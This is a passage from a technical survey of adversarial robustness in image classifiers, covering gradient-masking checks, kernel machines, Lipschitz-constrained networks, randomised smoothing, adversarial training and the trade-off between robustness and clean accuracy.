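They checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. It adds a tiny random pattern to all the pixel values, subtracts the same pattern from the original values, and compares the two losses. If SPSA succeeds more often than PGD, the computed gradients must be misleading. SPSA succeeded less often for the kernel machines in these checks. For example, at 8/255 on FashionMNIST, Gaussian logistic regression kept 78.5% accuracy under SPSA and 72.3% under PGD.

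The test did expose masking in a random feature classifier. This type of model approximates a kernel machine with a fixed number of randomly chosen functions, which makes it practical for large datasets. The classifier used 50,000 of these functions to approximate a Laplacian kernel and seemed to keep 84.6% accuracy on KMNIST at 8/255, but SPSA reduced this to 30.1%. Classifiers that approximated a Gaussian kernel showed no masking and became more robust as the number of functions grew.

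SPSA is only a partial check, however, because it estimates the slope by moving each pixel value by at most a quarter of a brightness step, so it struggles on a flat stretch for the same reason PGD does. The attacks also all used the cross-entropy loss rather than the ratio of the top two scores, which had raised the success rate from 24% to 100% for Han and Rubinstein. The paper tabulates SPSA results for Gaussian logistic regression on FashionMNIST and QMNIST, but not on KMNIST, where the 73.4% comes from.

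The guarantee from the RKHS norm is unlikely to cover that result either. A perturbation of 40/255 on a 28 by 28 image can have an ℓ2 length of 4.4. A two-class machine that fits labels of ±1 needs a slope below 0.23 to guarantee the label over that distance, which is possible only if any two training images with opposite labels are at least 8.8 apart. The robustness may still be real, since the guarantee is based on a worst case that attacks within an ℓ∞ budget rarely reach. But a result this far ahead of the others needs testing with attacks designed for kernel machines.

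### Why smoother kernels did worse

Yadav and colleagues found that making kernels smoother did not make them more robust. They varied the Matérn smoothness ν from 1/2 (Laplacian) to infinity (Gaussian) in ridge regression, keeping λ and the length scale σ the same. Robust accuracy fell as ν rose on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, with no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. With a Laplacian kernel, shorter length scales generally gave higher robust accuracy under strong attacks, sometimes with lower clean accuracy. With a Gaussian kernel, the effect of length scale varied more between datasets.

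One possible explanation, inferred here and not reported in the paper, is that a smooth kernel doesn't guarantee a smooth fitted function. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale σ, the slope of the fitted function f is at most ‖f‖/σ. When similar images have different labels, a larger σ can increase ‖f‖ enough to raise this limit.

The earlier example of points at 0, 1 and 2 with labels +1, −1 and +1 also shows what can happen to the decision boundary:

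| Kernel | Slope limit ‖f‖/σ | Distance from the outer points to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 3 | 8.7 | 0.30 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 3.7 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.48 |
| Laplacian, any σ | no limit of this form | 0.50 |

With σ = 3, the fitted function is almost a parabola. It can't turn sharply, so to reach −1 at the middle point, it crosses zero well before halfway from each outer point. The Laplacian function has a kink at each training point and crosses exactly halfway. Assuming more smoothness therefore brings the boundary closer to the two outer points.

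This explains the trend with ν better than the trend with σ. With the Laplacian kernel, the boundary in the example stays halfway for every σ, yet shorter length scales helped that kernel most consistently. A different effect may explain the trend with σ. When σ is very short, the nearest training example dominates the sum, and the machine labels an image much as a nearest-neighbour classifier would. When σ is long, thousands of distant examples contribute, and an attacker can gain a little from each, as in the linear explanation of adversarial examples.

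The trend could also be partly an artefact of the attack, since Yadav and colleagues used only PGD in these comparisons. Han and Rubinstein had earlier seen the same apparent benefit from short length scales, but it disappeared under a better attack.

### When the kernel learns features

An ordinary kernel treats all directions in pixel space alike. A recursive feature machine learns which directions matter:

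1. Train a kernel machine f in the usual way.
2. Compute the matrix M, the average over the training images of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ, where ∇f is the input gradient. M is large in directions in which the output changes quickly.
3. Replace K(x, x′) with K(√M x, √M x′), which stretches those directions and shrinks the others.
4. Train again with the new kernel, and repeat.

Feature learning raised the clean accuracy of a Gaussian kernel machine on SVHN from 62.6% to 82.5%. Under perturbations of size 2/255, the resulting recursive feature machine was still slightly more accurate than the original kernel machine (56.6% versus 53.9%), but at 8/255 it was less accurate (21.3% versus 34.4%). Yadav and colleagues also found that Laplacian kernel machines became less robust with more rounds of feature learning.

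The slope limit suggests a reason, though this is again an inference. With the new kernel, the limit becomes ‖f‖ · √μ/σ, where μ is the largest eigenvalue of M. Stretching the most sensitive direction raises this limit, as shortening the length scale does, so the output can change faster with the same norm. Shortening the length scale in all directions might still help because, as described above, it makes the machine depend on its nearest examples. Stretching only a few directions lets small changes along them dominate the distance between two images.

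However, learning features doesn't always make a model more fragile. On a dataset of phishing websites, a recursive feature machine kept 63.5% accuracy at the smallest budget, compared with 42.0% for a fully connected network and 31.1% for ridge regression. Shrinking irrelevant directions can create opportunities for an attacker, but it can also remove them.

The training objective also affects which features a model learns. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the NTK of convolutional networks as it changed during training. The kernel changed more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, but settled sooner. It also put more weight on its 20 largest eigenvalues, where robust features tend to be. Adversarial training may avoid the limits of lazy training by moving the network's weights far enough to change the kernel.

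### The claim that survives

Kernel machines, like deep networks, can change their predicted label near their training examples. Support vector machines were fooled in the same year as deep networks, and networks that behave as kernel machines can lose all their accuracy under attack.

There is reasonable evidence that well-tuned Gaussian and Laplacian kernel machines often withstand large perturbations better than ordinary networks on small greyscale images. The FashionMNIST results are hard to dismiss, but the CIFAR-10 results give little reason to extend this claim to photographs, and the largest advantages still need to be tested with stronger attacks.

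The mathematical claim still holds because it is conditional. If the fitted function has a large margin at an image and a low slope around it, no small perturbation can change the label. A Gaussian kernel makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the slope, but whether that limit is low enough depends on the data, the loss and the length scale. A deep network with a low enough slope would have the same guarantee.

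## What happens when smoothness is imposed on a deep network

If deep networks are fragile because nothing limits their slope, limiting it should push adversarial examples further from the original images. Researchers do this by restricting the network's weights or gradients, by averaging its predictions over random noise, or by adversarial training. All three make networks more robust, but they usually lower clean accuracy and require more computation, data or parameters. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels on clean images, so it does not favour a smoother network with these drawbacks.

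### Layers that cannot stretch

Designers can also limit the product of spectral norms, which was about 790,000 for AlexNet. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the product is also at most 1, and the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the ℓ2 norm. A margin of m then guarantees that the label stays the same within a radius of m/√2.

Most such designs use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. This avoids the main weakness of the product bound, which is loose when different layers stretch different directions. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep a weight matrix W orthogonal or nearly so. The first adds the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where I is the identity matrix. The second computes W from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives such a matrix. The third changes the training algorithm so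 that each update moves W from one orthogonal matrix to another.

A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't make a network robust by itself, since dividing AlexNet's scores by 790,000 would achieve it without changing a single label. Training therefore has to enlarge the margin while the layers hold the slope down, for example with the loss

max(0, √2·ε − m(x)),

which reaches zero only when the guaranteed radius is at least ε. For ε = 36/255, the margin has to be at least 0.2. The choice of loss also determines how much accuracy the network gives up. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* adjusts this balance with one setting of the loss, according to the 2025 paper.

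Brau and colleagues compare two networks at one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of 0.34, which guaranteed a radius of about 0.24. The ordinary network's margin was 30 times as large but fell about 100 times as fast as the second network's margin could.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest networks of this kind in *LipNeXt*. Their design avoids attention, the central operation of transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. It combines orthogonal matrices with operations that shift features to neighbouring positions in the image. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least the given size.

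| Data and network | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 72/255 | ℓ2 radius 108/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million parameters, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion parameters, trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

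These guarantees cover only small perturbations. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 108/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by 1.9 brightness steps. The guarantee therefore covers an ℓ∞ budget of just under 2/255, about a quarter of the usual one.

More data mattered as much as more parameters. Without generated images, enlarging the CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images to the larger network's training set raised that certified accuracy to 54.9%.

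A certificate can also be invalid if the program computes it incorrectly. The usual algorithm for a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, while an attack found adversarial examples within that radius for an even larger share of them.

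### Penalising slopes near the images

In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) consider a global limit on the Lipschitz constant L too crude. An ideal robust classifier has scores that are nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes. Those sharp changes make L large even if no image lies near them.

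Their guarantee uses only the slope within a ball of radius R around the image x. Suppose the network predicts class c, and let j be a rival. A perturbation δ reduces the lead of c over j by

∫₀¹ (∇f_j(x + tδ) − ∇f_c(x + tδ)) · δ dt,

which is at most ‖δ‖ times the largest value of ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖ inside the ball. No perturbation in the ball can therefore change the prediction from c to j if it is shorter than

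(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / max ‖∇f_c(z) − ∇f_j(z)‖, the maximum running over ‖z − x‖ ≤ R.

The guaranteed radius is the smallest such value over all rival classes, or R if R is smaller. Trying different values of R gives the best guarantee. For networks with one hidden layer, the local limits on the slope were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. With more layers, the calculation quickly becomes impractical.

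Hein and Andriushchenko then trained kernel machines and networks with a penalty on the differences between the classes' input gradients. The penalty increased both the guaranteed radius and the size of the perturbation an attack needed, with little or no loss of accuracy. In some of their examples, the attack had to change the image so much that its true class changed too. So at least simple models can be made smoother than ordinary training makes them while keeping almost the same accuracy.

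Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, link such penalties to the RKHS norm. They use a kernel built up in layers, whose RKHS contains convolutional networks with a smooth version of the ReLU. The kernel's map φ never increases the distance between two images, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

This is the slope limit of a Gaussian kernel machine with σ = 1. Nobody can compute ‖f‖ for a deep network, but it lies between two quantities that are easier to estimate:

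max ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f‖ ≤ ω(‖W₁‖, …, ‖W_L‖).

Here the function ω grows with the spectral norm of each of the L layers. Penalizing input gradients lowers an estimate of the left side, and penalizing spectral norms lowers the right side. Adversarial training is related to the left side, because for suitable losses its worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus ε‖f‖.

Lowering the left side doesn't guarantee a small ‖f‖. Bietti and colleagues warn that adversarial training may make the network stable only around the training examples, while ‖f‖ grows so that the network can fit the data better. Yet in their experiments, penalties on spectral norms alone improved robustness less than penalties based on gradients or attacks. Combining the two kinds overcame this weakness, which suggests that the slope near the images matters most.

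### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing limits the slope without changing the network's design. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each noisy copy with f and returns the most common answer.

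With two classes, the guarantee follows in four steps. Suppose f assigns a noisy copy of x to class A with probability p, where p is greater than one half.

1. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The smoothed classifier still answers A if f assigns more than half of the shifted cloud to A.
2. The proof uses nothing about f except p, so it considers the worst possible f: the classifier that has probability p for A at x and the lowest possible probability for A at x + δ.
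3. That worst classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, because the points furthest along δ gain the most probability from the shift. To give A a probability of p at x, the boundary must be at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. The shift moves the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖δ‖. The probability of A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

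With more classes, the guaranteed radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common class and the runner-up. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the noise itself has a typical length of 194, about 300 times the radius. Ford and colleagues' formula for errors in noise also gives 0.64 for a 10% error rate. They had to assume a flat boundary to estimate the distance, whereas here the flat boundary is the worst case, so the distance is guaranteed.

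*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is the probability of a class at x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however irregular f is. The slope of p(x) is therefore at most 0.4/σ. The noise level σ acts much like the length scale of a Gaussian kernel.

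Averaging alone can't repair every fragile classifier, however. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged. If a flat boundary leans close to the data, as Tanay and Griffin propose, it stays just as close after smoothing. The method works well only if f classifies noisy images correctly, so f needs training on such images, and strong noise hides details that help with classification. On ImageNet, the best noise level for each radius gave these results:

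| ℓ2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

Salman and colleagues raised the certified accuracy to 56% at radius 0.5 and 28% at radius 2 by training on attacks against the smoothed classifier. Ordinary adversarial training of f was noticeably less effective. On CIFAR-10, their best results, which used extra data, were 81% at radius 0.25 and 63% at radius 0.5.

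These 2019 results compare well with those of the newest Lipschitz networks. At radius 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images, compared with 22.4% for the two-billion-parameter network. But certifying one image by smoothing typically requires running the network on about 100,000 noisy copies, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in Salman and colleagues' tests). A Lipschitz network needs only a single pass, and its guarantee is deterministic.

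### Flattening the function around the data

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, but it gives the highest robust accuracy against known attacks at the usual perturbation budgets. It penalises a steep loss only within the budget around each training image. In kernel machines, it can make the function steeper overall.

The table shows leading models on RobustBench, which measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack and, for some models, stronger attacks. The clean accuracies and the last two rows come from Bunzel. MeanSparse modifies a network's features after adversarial training.

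| Data and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | – | about 74% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on CIFAR-10. RobustBench has already lowered the first MeanSparse figure, and stronger attacks could lower the other two too.

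Progress has slowed, and as of July 2026 the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They predict from their scaling law that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Brau and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as that training run. Part of the remaining 10% may be unreachable for any classifier, since roughly a tenth of the attacked images in the human study no longer fitted their original label.

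Generated images may help because each one adds another place where training flattens the function. The gains shrink as more images are added, at least for Lipschitz networks. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points to certified accuracy.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network can also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting n examples smoothly in d dimensions takes about n·d parameters, although about n are enough to fit them at all. For a model with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of

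√(nd/p),

if image vectors have a length of about 1. This holds for models that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise would allow a model that had learned only the true pattern.

In simplified form, the argument is a count of functions. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs, as it does on a high-dimensional sphere. The probability that such a function matches the noise in one label is only about exp(−d/L²), and the probability that it matches the noise in all n labels is about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of moderate size can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit every label.

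CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so a smooth fit needs about n·d = 154 million parameters. The lower limit on L is about 55 with only 50,000 parameters and about 1.5 with 64 million. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million images of 150,528 pixel values, n·d is about 193 billion. A two-billion-parameter network has far fewer parameters than that, and the lower limit on its L is about 10. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. The robust network that Vardi and colleagues constructed has one hidden unit per example and d weights per unit, so it also has about n·d parameters.

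The law is a reason to expect larger networks to be more robust. Hu and colleagues found this on 400 ImageNet classes, where certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0% as they widened their networks from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. But the law doesn't imply that training will find a smooth fit when one exists. On CIFAR-10, the law allows networks far smoother than those ordinary training produces, so too few parameters can't be the main cause of those networks' fragility.

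The law also depends on its assumptions. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values, so the effective d may be much smaller. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that without isoperimetry, a number of parameters on the order of n may be enough. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), the corresponding lower limit on L for general bounded data grows only as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, that factor is 1.004, so the limit is no real obstacle. Other work has extended the original law from squared error to common classification losses.

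### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget and 3.5 at the ℓ2 budget, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. A few robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, but by no more than 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one, but exact matches alone gave similar gaps of 4 to 14 points.

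Methods that guarantee robustness reduce clean accuracy more. On ImageNet, the best Lipschitz network reaches 57% and Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 reaches 67%, while the median for the ordinary networks in Bunzel's comparison is 83%.

Theorists have shown that such a trade-off is unavoidable for some data. In the earlier example with one strong cue and 1,000 weak ones, a classifier needs the weak cues for 99.9% accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all of them. The attack moves examples of one class to where the other class normally lies, so no classifier can label both correctly.

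The reply is that this can't happen if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose every image of class A is at least 2r from every image of class B. Let

F(x) = ½ · (distance from x to the nearest image in B − distance from x to the nearest image in A).

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so F has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At every image in A, the second distance is zero and F is at least r. At every image in B, F is at most −r. The sign of F therefore labels every image correctly, and no perturbation shorter than r changes the label.

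This reply is plausible for real photographs at the usual budgets. Apart from near-duplicates, almost any two photographs differ by more than 16 brightness steps in at least one pixel value, and most of the attacked images in the human study still fitted their labels. But F uses every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only a sample. Separation means that an accurate, robust classifier exists, but it may still be hard to learn from that sample. For example, Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres are separate classes, yet a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example fails on the outer sphere.

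If the trade-off comes from limited data and imperfect training, it should shrink with more data and better training, and it has. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Over the same period, the accuracy of the best ordinary model rose only from 87.5% to 91.0%. In Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training with generated images raised both clean and certified accuracy.

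### Smooth everywhere, and in which norm?

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, object that a global limit on the Lipschitz constant wastes capacity by forcing the network to be smooth where there are no data. On two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, a four-layer network whose layers all had a spectral norm of 1 fitted the data poorly, while one with a gradient penalty near the data fitted well. Raising the limit to 10, or enlarging the data, largely fixed the first network's fit.

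However, a global limit on the Lipschitz constant doesn't rule out any decision boundary. For any two-class classifier, let F(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. F gives the same labels as the original classifier, its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its absolute value at each image is the distance an attack has to cover. The waste must therefore come from what restricted layers can represent and how the loss trains them. Layers of ordinary ReLUs with limited norms can't compute an absolute value without shrinking some gradients. Brau and colleagues describe newer designs that can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, though the proofs cover only networks with a single output.

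The choice of norm is harder to avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove that randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness within an ℓ2 ball but not beyond it when only the class probabilities under noise are known. A network trained to resist changes of eight brightness steps per pixel value has no particular protection against large changes to a few pixel values. *Auto-ART* (2026) used ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks to test ten models from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes), and found failures that single-norm testing had missed.

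No norm on pixel values matches what people see as similar. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change in the ℓ2 norm, while erasing a small but important detail can be a small one. A network can therefore also be too smooth, so that its prediction stays the same when a change alters the true label. Bietti and colleagues' RKHS norm partly addresses this mismatch, because with suitable pooling layers it also limits the effect of small shifts and rotations.

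Rosca and colleagues suggest measuring distance between learned features instead of pixels. The features must then be smooth themselves, changing only slightly when the pixels change slightly. On SVHN, learning a distance measure made Yadav and colleagues' recursive feature machine less robust to larger perturbations.
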